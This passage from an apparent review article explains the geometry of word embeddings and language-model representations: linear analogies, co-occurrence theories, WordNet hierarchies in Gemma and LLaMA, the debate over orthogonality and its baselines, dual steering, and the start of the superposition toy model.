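| Opposites with no middle ground | up, down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25% |
| Animal and its young | cat, kitten | 2% |
| Member and group | player, team | 0% |
| Noun plus "-less" | life, lifeless | 0% |

Even the relation between male and female words, the source of the famous example, passes only a quarter of the time.

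Some failures follow from the arithmetic. If Los Angeles + r = California and San Diego + r = California, then the two cities must have the same vector, so a fixed offset cannot exactly represent a relation that sends many words to one. It also cannot exactly represent a relation that runs both ways, because if up + r = down and down + r = up, then r is zero and "up" and "down" have the same vector. Neither argument explains the poor result for "-less", where each noun has its own partner.

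### Parallelograms and human judgement

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram in 1973, long before word2vec, as a model of how people reason. They placed animals in a low-dimensional space using multidimensional scaling, which turns similarity judgements into positions, and then completed parallelograms to answer questions such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?". The method worked well, but only on this small set of animal words.

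Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, tested vector analogies on ten kinds of relation. People rated how similar the relation in one word pair was to the relation in another, and the researchers compared these ratings with the cosine between the pairs' difference vectors. The cosine predicted the ratings best for pairs such as "soldier" and "gun". It did not predict them at all for synonyms, opposites and pairs such as "fire" and "cold", where the second word names something the first is not.

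Chen and colleagues also found that similarity ratings sometimes depend on which pair comes first. No cosine or distance can reproduce this, because both are the same in either order. Of 500 comparisons, 77 received significantly different ratings when the order changed, against about 25 expected by chance. People rated the similarity at 6.10 out of 7 when they saw "hairdresser, comb" before "pitcher, baseball", and at 4.84 in the opposite order. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pair brings a relation to mind. A hairdresser handles a comb and a pitcher handles a baseball, but someone who sees the pitcher first may think of a position in a team. A single difference vector for each pair cannot change with the relation a person has in mind.

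Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) studied how people complete analogies when they can answer freely. They found that the parallelogram tended to capture the most popular answers, but simpler rules, such as choosing a word similar to the third term, better accounted for the full range of answers. They concluded that the parallelogram may be a poor model of how people produce analogies.

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that people recognise good analogies better than they produce them. They gave the same 846 questions to six language models and had people rate a large share of the human and model answers. Answers from five of the six models received significantly higher ratings than the human answers, though the largest advantage was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage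 came from a long tail of poor human answers and disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. Among those, people still preferred answers that used rarer words and came closer to completing a parallelogram in GloVe.

This supports the parallelogram as a description of what makes a word analogy good. It is not evidence that the language models use parallelograms internally, because Liu and colleagues measured every answer in GloVe's space rather than in the models' activations.

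### Explanations from word counts

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other, so an explanation of its parallelograms has to start with those co-occurrences. Its skip-gram model gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour, or context word. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, if training fits the data perfectly, the dot product of word x's vector with word w's context vector is their pointwise mutual information, PMI(x, w), minus a constant.

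Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, use this to prove a condition that the inventors of GloVe had conjectured. Take the dot product of any context vector w with the difference king − queen. The constants cancel, and so do the overall frequencies of w, which leaves

w · (king − queen) = log [ P(w | king) / P(w | queen) ].

Let P(w | king) be the probability of finding the word w near "king", and define it similarly for the other words. If the context vectors span the whole space, king − queen equals man − woman exactly when P(w | king) / P(w | queen) equals P(w | man) / P(w | woman) for every word w. For example, if the two differences are equal, a word that is twice as common near "king" as near "queen" is also twice as common near "man" as near "woman".

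They also derive a condition on the four words alone. If the word vectors form a perfect parallelogram, "king" and "queen" must have the same co-occurrence shifted PMI, defined as PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y), as "man" and "woman". This is because opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths and, under further assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as this quantity rises. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, accuracy was lower for relations whose pairs had more varied values (correlation −0.70).

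Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object that equal opposite sides do not make a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The current version of the theorem also requires the four points to lie in one plane, but this still does not guarantee a parallelogram. If "king" is at (2, 0), "queen" at (1, 1), "man" at (−1, 1) and "woman" at (−2, 0), opposite sides have equal lengths, but the step from "king" to "queen" is (−1, 1) and the step from "man" to "woman" is (−1, −1). The result about ratios does not have this problem.

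Allen and Hospedales take a different route, through paraphrase. One set of words paraphrases another if the same words tend to appear around both. In their account, "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that "man" and "queen" together paraphrase "woman" and "king" together. They prove that

queen = king − man + woman + error,

and divide the error into parts with separate meanings. One part measures how far the two sets are from being paraphrases. The others measure how strongly the words within each set depend on one another, both overall and given each neighbouring word. These dependence terms appear in pairs with opposite signs, so they largely cancel if "man" and "queen" depend on each other about as much as "woman" and "king" do. In vectors from a small corpus, the total error was smallest for "queen", as they had predicted.

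The equation holds for any four words, but the error is large if they do not form an analogy. Errors can also cancel by accident, which produces false positives. Both proofs show which patterns in text produce parallelograms, but not why text has those patterns or how many dimensions the vectors need.

### Words as lists of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains linear analogies with a model of text. Each word is a list of d attributes with values of +1 or −1, such as royal or not and male or female. The central assumption is that the attributes affect co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, both values of each attribute are equally common. The co-occurrence ratio of two words is then multiplied by 1 + sₖ if they agree on attribute k and by 1 − sₖ if they differ, where the strength sₖ lies between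 0 and 1. The PMI is the logarithm of this ratio.

Suppose there are two attributes, royalty with strength 0.6 and gender with strength 0.3. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12. The ratio is 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 for "king" and "man", and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for "king" and "woman". The task is to find a vector for each word so that the dot products reproduce these ratios or their logarithms.

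Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. The royalty term is log 1.6 if the words agree and log 0.4 if they differ. These two values lie 0.69 above and below their midpoint. The midpoint is the same for every pair of words, so it has no effect on analogies. A coordinate of ±√0.69, or ±0.83, reproduces the rest, because two such coordinates multiply to +0.69 if their signs agree and to −0.69 if they don't. The same steps give ±0.56 for gender. With male as −1 and female as +1, the words have these coordinates:

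| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.83 | −0.56 |
| woman | −0.83 | +0.56 |
| king | +0.83 | −0.56 |
| queen | +0.83 | +0.56 |

King − man + woman is (0.83, 0.56), exactly the vector for "queen". The analogy holds for any strengths and any number of attributes because the logarithm splits into one term per attribute.

The raw ratio doesn't split in this way. Writing a and b for the attribute values of the two words, it is

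(1 + 0.6 a₁b₁)(1 + 0.3 a₂b₂) = 1 + 0.6 a₁b₁ + 0.3 a₂b₂ + 0.18 a₁a₂b₁b₂.

The square roots of 0.6 and 0.3 give coordinates of ±0.77 for royalty and ±0.55 for gender. The last term adds a coordinate of ±0.42 for the product of the two attributes. This coordinate is positive for "man" and "queen" and negative for "woman" and "king", so king − man + woman is −0.42 − 0.42 − 0.42, or about −1.27, while "queen" is at +0.42. The landing point is 1.70 from "queen" and 1.39 from "king". The step from "man" to "woman" has a cosine of 0.25 with the step from "king" to "queen", well below the 0.5 needed for the landing point to be closer to "queen" than to "king".

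Dropping the product coordinate would repair the analogy, but shortening the vectors removes the weakest components first, which may mean losing a real attribute before the product. Suppose a third attribute, grammatical number (singular or plural), has a strength of 0.1. The product of royalty and gender is stronger, at 0.18, so any vector long enough to include number also includes the product. In simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strengths, vectors based on the logarithm solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions, while vectors based on the raw ratio typically never reached a perfect score.

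Korchinski and colleagues tested this on real text by building vectors from the co-occurrences of 10,000 words in Wikipedia and running the 19,544 analogies of the word2vec test. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, because some pairs of words never occur together and zero has no logarithm. As predicted, vectors built from the logarithm were more accurate than vectors built from the raw ratio, and their accuracy levelled off as they grew longer.

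The model also explains why an analogy still works even if its word pairs never appear together in the training text, so that "king" is never near "queen" or "man" near "woman", as Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported in 2020. A model with eight attributes has 256 words, and each word has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone. Deleting that pair removes one of the 256 entries that determine the word's vector. "King" still occurs more often with "uncle" than with "aunt", while the reverse is true of "queen", so nearly all the evidence about gender remains. In general, the damage grows at most with the square root of the number of words, while the contribution of each attribute grows in proportion to the number of words. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the pairs for each relation from the Wikipedia counts, accuracy barely fell.

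The result also holds when most of the vocabulary is removed. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words, and analogies still worked very well after Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of those words and added noise to the counts.

The model's weak point is its assumption that attributes are independent. This guarantees that the ratios in Ethayarajh and colleagues' condition match, so for the logarithm, the parallelogram follows almost immediately. The model is more informative about why the logarithm works better, how many dimensions are enough, and why deleting pairs does so little harm. It doesn't predict which real relations behave like independent attributes, and the BATS results suggest that many do not. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy. Other researchers have proposed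 related co-occurrence theories for trees and circles.

### Relations inside transformers

Word2vec assigns each word one vector, but a transformer computes a new activation for "king" in every sentence. The transformer's unembedding vectors are fixed, however, and Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts and found offsets between these vectors that line up much better than chance. This result doesn't establish whether the model uses such offsets to answer questions.

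In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that adding a vector to the activation is a key step when language models name capital cities, capitalise words and put verbs into the past tense. The models used this mechanism when they had to recall an answer from training, but not when they could copy it from the prompt.

Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, replaced the fixed offset with a more general rule:

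object ≈ W × subject + b.

The subject is the activation for, say, a city, and the object is the activation the model uses to produce its answer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject in the relation. A fixed offset is the special case in which W leaves the subject unchanged.

The matrix can handle relations that map several words to one. Let Los Angeles be (1, 2), San Diego (1, −1) and Chicago (3, 1), and let California be (1, 4) and Illinois (3, 4). The steps from city to state are (0, 2), (0, 5) and (0, 3), so no single offset fits. Multiplying by a matrix that keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero, then adding (0, 4), maps all three cities to the right state.

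In a model with 4,096 dimensions, W has almost 17 million entries, so a matrix fitted freely to a few dozen examples could match them without revealing anything about the model. Hernandez and colleagues instead derived W from the model's Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the subject's activation. The resulting rule reproduced the model's answers for some factual, commonsense and grammatical relations. For many others, the model answered correctly but no such linear rule reproduced its answers.

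Frequency may account for part of this difference. Lee and colleagues review work by Merullo and others (2025), who found that capitals had linear structure in GPT-J and OLMo 7B but the rarer chief executives did not.

The older word vectors show a similar pattern. Ethayarajh and colleagues report 95.4% accuracy for well-known countries and their capitals, which co-occur a median of about 3,400 times in Wikipedia. For countries and their currencies, the median is 19 and accuracy is 9.2%. They attribute the difference to noise, which affects frequent pairs less because training fits their counts more closely. Across all 14 relations in their table, median frequency and accuracy have a rank correlation of about 0.7.

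Frequency does not fully explain accuracy, though. American cities and their states have the highest median frequency, about 4,500, but an accuracy of only 74.4%, and many cities share the same state. Capitals and chief executives also differ in more than frequency, since companies replace their chief executives much more often than countries change their capitals.

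## The WordNet hierarchy in language models

Many concepts form hierarchies. For example, a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and an animal is an organism. WordNet, a large database of English, groups synonyms into sets called synsets and links each synset to more general ones. Researchers can compare this hierarchy with the vectors in a language model.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predicted that each step down the tree adds a component at right angles to everything above it. For example, the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They confirmed this in two models, but critics soon found the same right angles in made-up hierarchies.

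### Whitening and the causal inner product

Since the model's predictions do not determine angles, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) based their rule for measuring them on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. Sex and language are an example, since "king" can become "queen", "roi" or "reine". A causal inner product is any rule under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

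To estimate such a rule, Park and colleagues whiten the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − average γ).

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every item in the vocabulary weighted equally. It measures how much each entry varies and how pairs of entries vary together. In the earlier example of the four points (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the entries have variances 9 and 1, so whitening divides the first entry by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, which turns the rectangle into a square.

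The activation gets the inverse transformation, ℓ(x) = Cov(γ)^(1/2) × λ(x), so all probabilities stay the same. The ordinary dot product then serves as the causal inner product, and activations and unembedding vectors can share one space.

### Concept vectors with a length

The male–female direction comes from pairs such as "king" and "queen", but "animal" has no such pairs, because no word means "dog" without being an animal. Park and colleagues therefore define the "animal" vector by its effect: adding it to the final activation must make animal words more likely without changing any causally separable concept or any choice further down the tree. If adding it also made mammal words more likely relative to bird words, the vector would mix "animal" with "mammal".

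This requirement fixes the dot products. Adding a vector ℓ to the activation changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by ℓ · (g("dog") − g("cat")). Both words are animals, so for the "animal" vector the change must be zero, and the two words must have the same dot product with it. The same argument gives all non-animal words a common value, which a shift of the origin sets to zero. If u is the "animal" direction with length one, then for some positive number b

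u · g(y) = b for every animal word y, and 0 for every other word.

Park and colleagues give the concept vector this length, so ℓ(animal) = b × u. Earlier work had assigned each concept only a direction, with no fixed length. Subtracting one concept from another makes sense only if both have fixed lengths.

The right angles follow in three steps.

1. The difference ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) has the same dot product with every mammal word, and a lower one with every other animal word. It therefore represents the contrast between mammals and the remaining animals.
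2. This contrast lies below "animal" in the tree, so adding ℓ(animal) must not affect it.
3. Under the causal inner product, ℓ(animal) must then be orthogonal to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal).

Suppose the vector for "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "bird" is (2, 0, 1). The steps from "animal" to "mammal", (0, 1, 0), and from "mammal" to "bird", (0, −1, 1), are both at right angles to "animal". The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because both contain the "animal" vector. Under the theory, siblings in the tree should therefore have similar vectors, and more specific concepts should have longer ones. Park and colleagues suggest that this overlap may make it hard for sparse autoencoders to separate such concepts.

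A category with several members, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one corner for each member. Two members give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. These shapes are called simplices, and they have the fewest corners possible for their dimension. Park and colleagues prove that a category forms a simplex if the model can vary the probabilities of its members freely. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on one line, moving along it could not make "fish" more likely without changing the odds of "mammal" against "bird". According to the theory, every bird word should land at the same point when projected onto the polytope's plane, and every fish word at another.

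### Tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B. They assigned each WordNet synset all the words below it, so that "dog" counts under both "mammal" and "animal", and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept only the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets.

They then estimated a vector for each synset with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups of points. The variant averages the synset's whitened word vectors, then reduces the weight of directions in which those vectors differ. The resulting vector has roughly the same dot product with each of the synset's word vectors, as the theory requires.

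In their best test, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of a synset's words and projected the held-out 30% onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most synsets, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. After the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also averaged about 0.

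They also tested whether a concept vector changes only its own concept. For three pairs of contrasts, they calculated how the log odds change when the contrast higher in the tree is added to the activation with length one:

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Change in a contrast further down |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
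| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average shifts fit the theory well, but individual word pairs vary widely. For a mammal word against a reptile word, the standard deviation is 1.22, and a shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4. The average is near zero because shifts in opposite directions cancel. The table is also weaker evidence than a steering experiment. The change in log odds is ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) in every context, so the calculation restates the geometry of the word vectors and involves no generated text. Park and colleagues had also estimated the concept vectors from the full word lists, which include the words compared in the table.

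As the main prediction requires, the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero across the noun hierarchy. Centring the unembedding vectors without whitening them moved the cosines well away from zero, so the right angles depend on the chosen inner product. Results for verbs in Gemma and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

### Made-up hierarchies

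Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on concepts that should not have this geometry. They tested words for emotions, such as joy and sadness, and five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. In every case the plots showed right angles and polytopes much like those for animals.

They explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Suppose that whitening has made the six token vectors orthogonal, each with length one. Now invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes", and in which a alone is a "lant". A concept's vector must have the same dot product with each of its tokens, and this dot product must equal the vector's squared length. For "blegg", the average (a + b + c)/3 meets both conditions, because its dot product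 with a is 1/3 and its squared length is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. The vector for "lant" is a itself, and the predicted right angle appears:

(a + b + c)/3 · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c, but this relation fails for it, since (a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2. With the average instead of the sum, their argument works for any invented hierarchy. If a parent has n tokens and a child has m of them, the dot product of their averages is m × 1/n × 1/m = 1/n. The squared length of the parent's average is n × 1/n², which is also 1/n. The difference is therefore always zero, whatever the tokens mean.

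Gemma has about 256,000 vocabulary items and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be orthogonal to one another. But whitening evens out their spread, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are close to orthogonal, so made-up hierarchies should approximately satisfy the predictions.

The polytopes are even easier to obtain. Any three points that do not lie on one line form a triangle, and a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex. Park replied that the theory makes a stronger prediction, that words cluster at the corners. But this also happens in the six-token example, where a, b and c all project exactly onto the "blegg" corner if they are used to define it. A test of the clustering would need words that were not used to define the corners, and Park and colleagues' plots of the animal categories use the same words to define the corners and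 to show the clustering.

Golechha and colleagues also disagreed with Park about the emotion words. They expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and objected that if opposites are orthogonal, it is impossible to steer both ways along one line. Park replied that the plot they criticized did not contain an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22. A small positive value is reasonable for two kinds of emotion, because they occur in similar contexts and may both become more likely at once. It also means that subtracting the sadness vector would not steer the model towards joy.

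### Random parents, shuffled words and split data

Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the published paper contains three.

The random-parent baseline replaces each concept's true parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine between this parent and the difference (child minus parent) is then far from zero. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that high dimensions alone do not explain the right angles. Lee and colleagues point out that this contrast is nearly automatic, because an unrelated parent r is almost orthogonal to the child m, so r · (m − r) is about −|r|², which cannot be zero. For example, if m is (1, 0) and r is (0, 1), then m − r is (1, −1), and its cosine with r is −1/√2, or about −0.71. Made-up concepts also pass this test. The cosine for "lant" is 0 with its assigned parent "blegg" and −0.5 with the wrong parent "rube".

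For the shuffled baseline, Park and colleagues assigned the unembedding vectors to words at random but kept WordNet's nested word lists, and the right angles still appeared. In an appendix, they derive this result from the nesting alone, using much the same calculation as for the bleggs.

In the split-data test, Park and colleagues estimated each synset's vector from its own random 70% of words, so the sample for "mammal" was no longer a subset of the sample for "animal". The cosines stayed near zero with the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors, a value Park and colleagues call highly nontrivial for a space of this size.

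A short calculation with simple averages explains the −0.2. These averages are similar to the estimated vectors, according to the paper's appendix. Suppose "animal" has 200 words, 100 of them for mammals, and all word vectors are orthogonal with length one. The sample for "animal" contains 140 words and the sample for "mammal" contains 70, with about 49 words in both.

1. Only the shared words contribute to the dot product of the two averages, which is 49/(140 × 70) = 0.0050.
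2. The squared length of the "animal" average is 1/140, or 0.0071.
3. The dot product of "animal" with "mammal minus animal" is therefore 0.0050 − 0.0071 = −0.0021.
4. Dividing by the two lengths, 0.085 and 0.107, gives a cosine of −0.24.

When the parent is three times as large as the child, the cosine is −0.19. Shuffled vectors give a negative cosine because 30% of the child's words are missing from the parent's sample, and a missing word's vector is unrelated to those of the remaining words.

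The split-data test shows that, in the real vectors, words drawn separately from one category share a component that neither nesting nor high dimensions can produce. The held-out words that projected close to 1 support this more directly. Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" also support it, because their vectors had a noticeable cosine in the real data and one near zero after shuffling.

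The test provides weaker evidence for the right angle itself. Once animal words share a component, the right angle requires only that mammals lie no further along it than other animals do. The estimation method makes this more likely because it searches for a direction along which the sampled animal words differ as little as possible.

### A tree from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation for the shared component. Their theory starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's tree occur near each other more often in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism".

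They measure co-occurrence with a bounded relative of pointwise mutual information:

M(i, j) = 2 × (R − 1)/(R + 1), where R = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)).

If two words occur together as often as chance predicts, R is 1 and M is 0. In the earlier example of "January" and "February", R is 100 and M is 1.96, just below the maximum of 2. In English Wikipedia, average M fell with the number of steps d between two words in the tree, roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). This formula gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.01 for words four steps apart.

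Word2vec-style embeddings are, to a good approximation, vectors whose dot products reproduce M. The fitted curve therefore predicts the arrangement of a whole family of words. Take "organism", with "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". Filling in M for all pairs of these seven words and computing the principal components, without subtracting the average first, gives this order:

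| Component | Variation along it | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | Nothing: all seven words lie on the same side |
| 2 | 2.71 | Plants from animals |
| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | Flower from tree, and bird from fish |
| 5 to 7 | 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06 | General words from specific ones |

The contrast between "flower" and "tree" forms a separate component because every word outside this pair is equally far from both, so its effects on the two cancel. The contrast between plants and animals is larger because more words reinforce it. "Plant", "flower" and "tree" occur with one another more often than with the animal words. Nava and Wyart prove that for any tree with the same number of branches at every fork, the main splits come in order from coarse to fine if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. They call this pattern hierarchical splitting geometry. WordNet's branches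 are irregular, so the theory describes them only approximately.

For the organism tree, the leading components of both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors followed the predicted pattern. To test it more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words. They compared the first k components in theory with the first k in the data:

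g(k) = (1/k) × |UᵀV|².

The columns of U are the first k components from the data, the columns of V are the first k from the theory, and |UᵀV|² is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets. The score is 1 if the sets span the same space, and averages k/15 for a random set. Comparing whole sets avoids a problem with components of equal variation. Components 3 and 4 in the table both have a variation of 1.80, so any mixture of the two fits the theory equally well, and small errors in the data determine which mixture appears.

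Both kinds of vectors scored well above a baseline that shuffled vectors among words across the vocabulary. They also beat a stricter baseline that kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree, which rules out the possibility that any 15 related words would score as well. The result also held for a different decay curve, for Gemma vectors without whitening, and for most of the 144 root words that have suitable trees of seven words.

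Nava and Wyart next repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors that contained only the fitted curve, using the same estimation method with a separate 70% of words for each synset. The cosines between parents and the steps to their children again clustered near zero, though with a wider spread than in Gemma. The cosines were far from zero in a baseline with random parents, as Lee and colleagues' argument implies they must be, but they were also far from zero in a more informative baseline with shuffled vectors.

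A model can therefore produce these angles without a special mechanism for hierarchies. This does not establish that co-occurrence causes them in Gemma. Nava and Wyart did not test whether changing the training text changes the geometry, and their theory covers word2vec-style embeddings, not the training of transformers. They also left out ambiguous words, which a transformer can interpret from context. Still, the coarse-to-fine order is a stricter test of the theory than a right angle, because shuffled words do not reproduce it.

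Other researchers build hierarchies into the space from the start by using hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. Lee and colleagues note that the hyperbolic embeddings Nickel and Kiela introduced in 2017 capture trees in fewer dimensions than flat embeddings do. Park and colleagues found no connection between hierarchies and hyperbolic space in language models.

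### Middle layers and longer names

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the last layer and to words that form a single token, which excludes "Babe Ruth" and most other names. Nava and Wyart examined the middle layers of Gemma-2B and a small Llama model, giving each model one word or term at a time. The predicted components were detectable in those layers, but much weaker than in the unembedding vectors.

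In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used prompts that express the relation, such as "Osaka is part of". Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, extends the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations such as the one between a country and its capital.

1. Take the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in one layer, and the activation for "Japan" in another.
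2. Derive the linear map from child to parent, with a separate map for each subject area and each level of the tree.
3. Run the map backwards from "Japan", keeping only the strongest directions of its matrix.
4. Average the results over the examples that belong to "Japan" and scale the average to length one. This is the concept vector for "part of Japan".

Accuracy is the share of test items whose activation has its highest dot product with the correct parent's vector. In the intervention test, Sakata and colleagues steer the model by editing its activations at every layer. For the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they subtract the vector for France and add the vector for Germany. They count a success if Germany becomes more likely than France.

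They fitted the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For locations, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania for fitting, and Asia and Africa for testing. They tested four models and kept only relations that the models already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. The smallest and largest models gave these results:

| Subject area | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy, Qwen3 14B | Interventions, Llama 3.2 3B | Interventions, Qwen3 14B |
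|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

Some classifications are right at one level of the hierarchy and wrong at another. Llama 3.1 8B's activations placed dolphins among the cetaceans but cetaceans among the fish. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but in Eastern Asia at the next level up. An intervention changed Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player in the model, but one meant to change LeBron James to a tennis player left him a basketball player.

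The gap between the two measures is largest in Qwen3 14B, where the vectors identify an organism's parent 80% of the time but change the answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that drive this model's answers may not be linear. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the reported settings for high accuracy and successful interventions. The experiments still test whether the model uses the hierarchy, which the calculations on unembedding vectors could not do.

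Sakata and colleagues' method beat simpler ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, its interventions on concepts of people worked 65% of the time, compared with 32% for vectors from a linear classifier and 10% for plain averages of the child concepts' activations. Park and colleagues measured something close to these averages in the last layer, so vectors that describe the hierarchy well there do not necessarily steer a model well in its middle layers.

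Both scores peaked when the backward map kept 150 to 250 directions in a space of 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues also fitted a map on one subject area and applied it to another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but interventions succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of areas almost never. Each area seems to have its own set of directions that affect the answer.

They also argue that the hierarchies have similar shapes in these subspaces. They compared the clouds of concept vectors using persistent homology, which records the clusters and holes in a set of points as one gradually joins nearby points. The average distance between two hierarchical subject areas was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical area and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews. Part of this gap may come from the processing, because the hierarchical points had gone through the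 backward map and the averaging, while the nouns were raw activations.

### Dual steering

These interventions add the same vector, up to its length, whatever the model is about to say. Whitening has a similar limitation, because it gives every vocabulary item equal weight even when the context makes only a few of them likely. In 2026, Park and others proposed dual steering, which takes the model's current predictions into account. It applies to the last layer and uses the average unembedding vector, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

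φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) × γ(y).

Ordinary steering with a probe β adds a multiple of β to the activation λ. Dual steering adds it to φ instead, then finds the activation that produces the new φ. Of all activations with the same probe reading, this one changes the model's predictions least in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0) and "reine" at (1, 1). The first entry marks female words and the second marks French ones. When the activation is at (0, 0), each word has a probability of 1/3. Ordinary steering towards female words adds a multiple of (1, 0) to the activation. When this lowers the probability of "king" to 1/6, it raises those of "queen" and "reine" to 5/12 each, so the probability of a French word rises from 33% to 42%.

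Dual steering moves φ from (2/3, 1/3) to (5/6, 1/3). The second entry, the probability of French, stays at 1/3, while "king" falls to 1/6 and "queen" rises to 1/2. The activation that produces these probabilities is about (1.10, −0.41). It has moved against the French direction to compensate for the vocabulary's only French word being female.

For small steps, the dual steering vector is the probe multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, where each word is weighted by its current probability. The 2023 paper's causal inner product gives the same formula with equal weights. Under dual steering, the best steering vector for a concept therefore changes with the context, even when the probe stays fixed.

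## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Gemma-2B's word vectors far outnumber its dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal, and the same is true of any set of features that outnumbers the dimensions. Superposition means representing such a set with directions that overlap. Because of the overlap, one active feature affects the reading of another, which is called interference. In the first toy networks researchers studied, the features were unrelated, and training pushed their vectors apart. Features from real text are correlated, and training can move the vectors of related features closer together.

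### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The network receives a list x of d feature values, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than d, and tries to rebuild the original list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column i is the vector wᵢ that represents feature i. Multiplying x by W compresses it, and multiplying the result by Wᵀ reads the features back with the same vectors. The bias b adds a fixed number to each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For a single feature, this comes to

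outputᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ),

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Features in the toy model are sparse, which means that each is zero for most inputs, and they occur independently of one another.

Suppose two features share one dimension. The network can give them the vectors 1 and −1. The input (0.8, 0) then produces (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU changes the −0.8 to 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both features are present, as in (0.8, 0.5), they partly cancel and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both.

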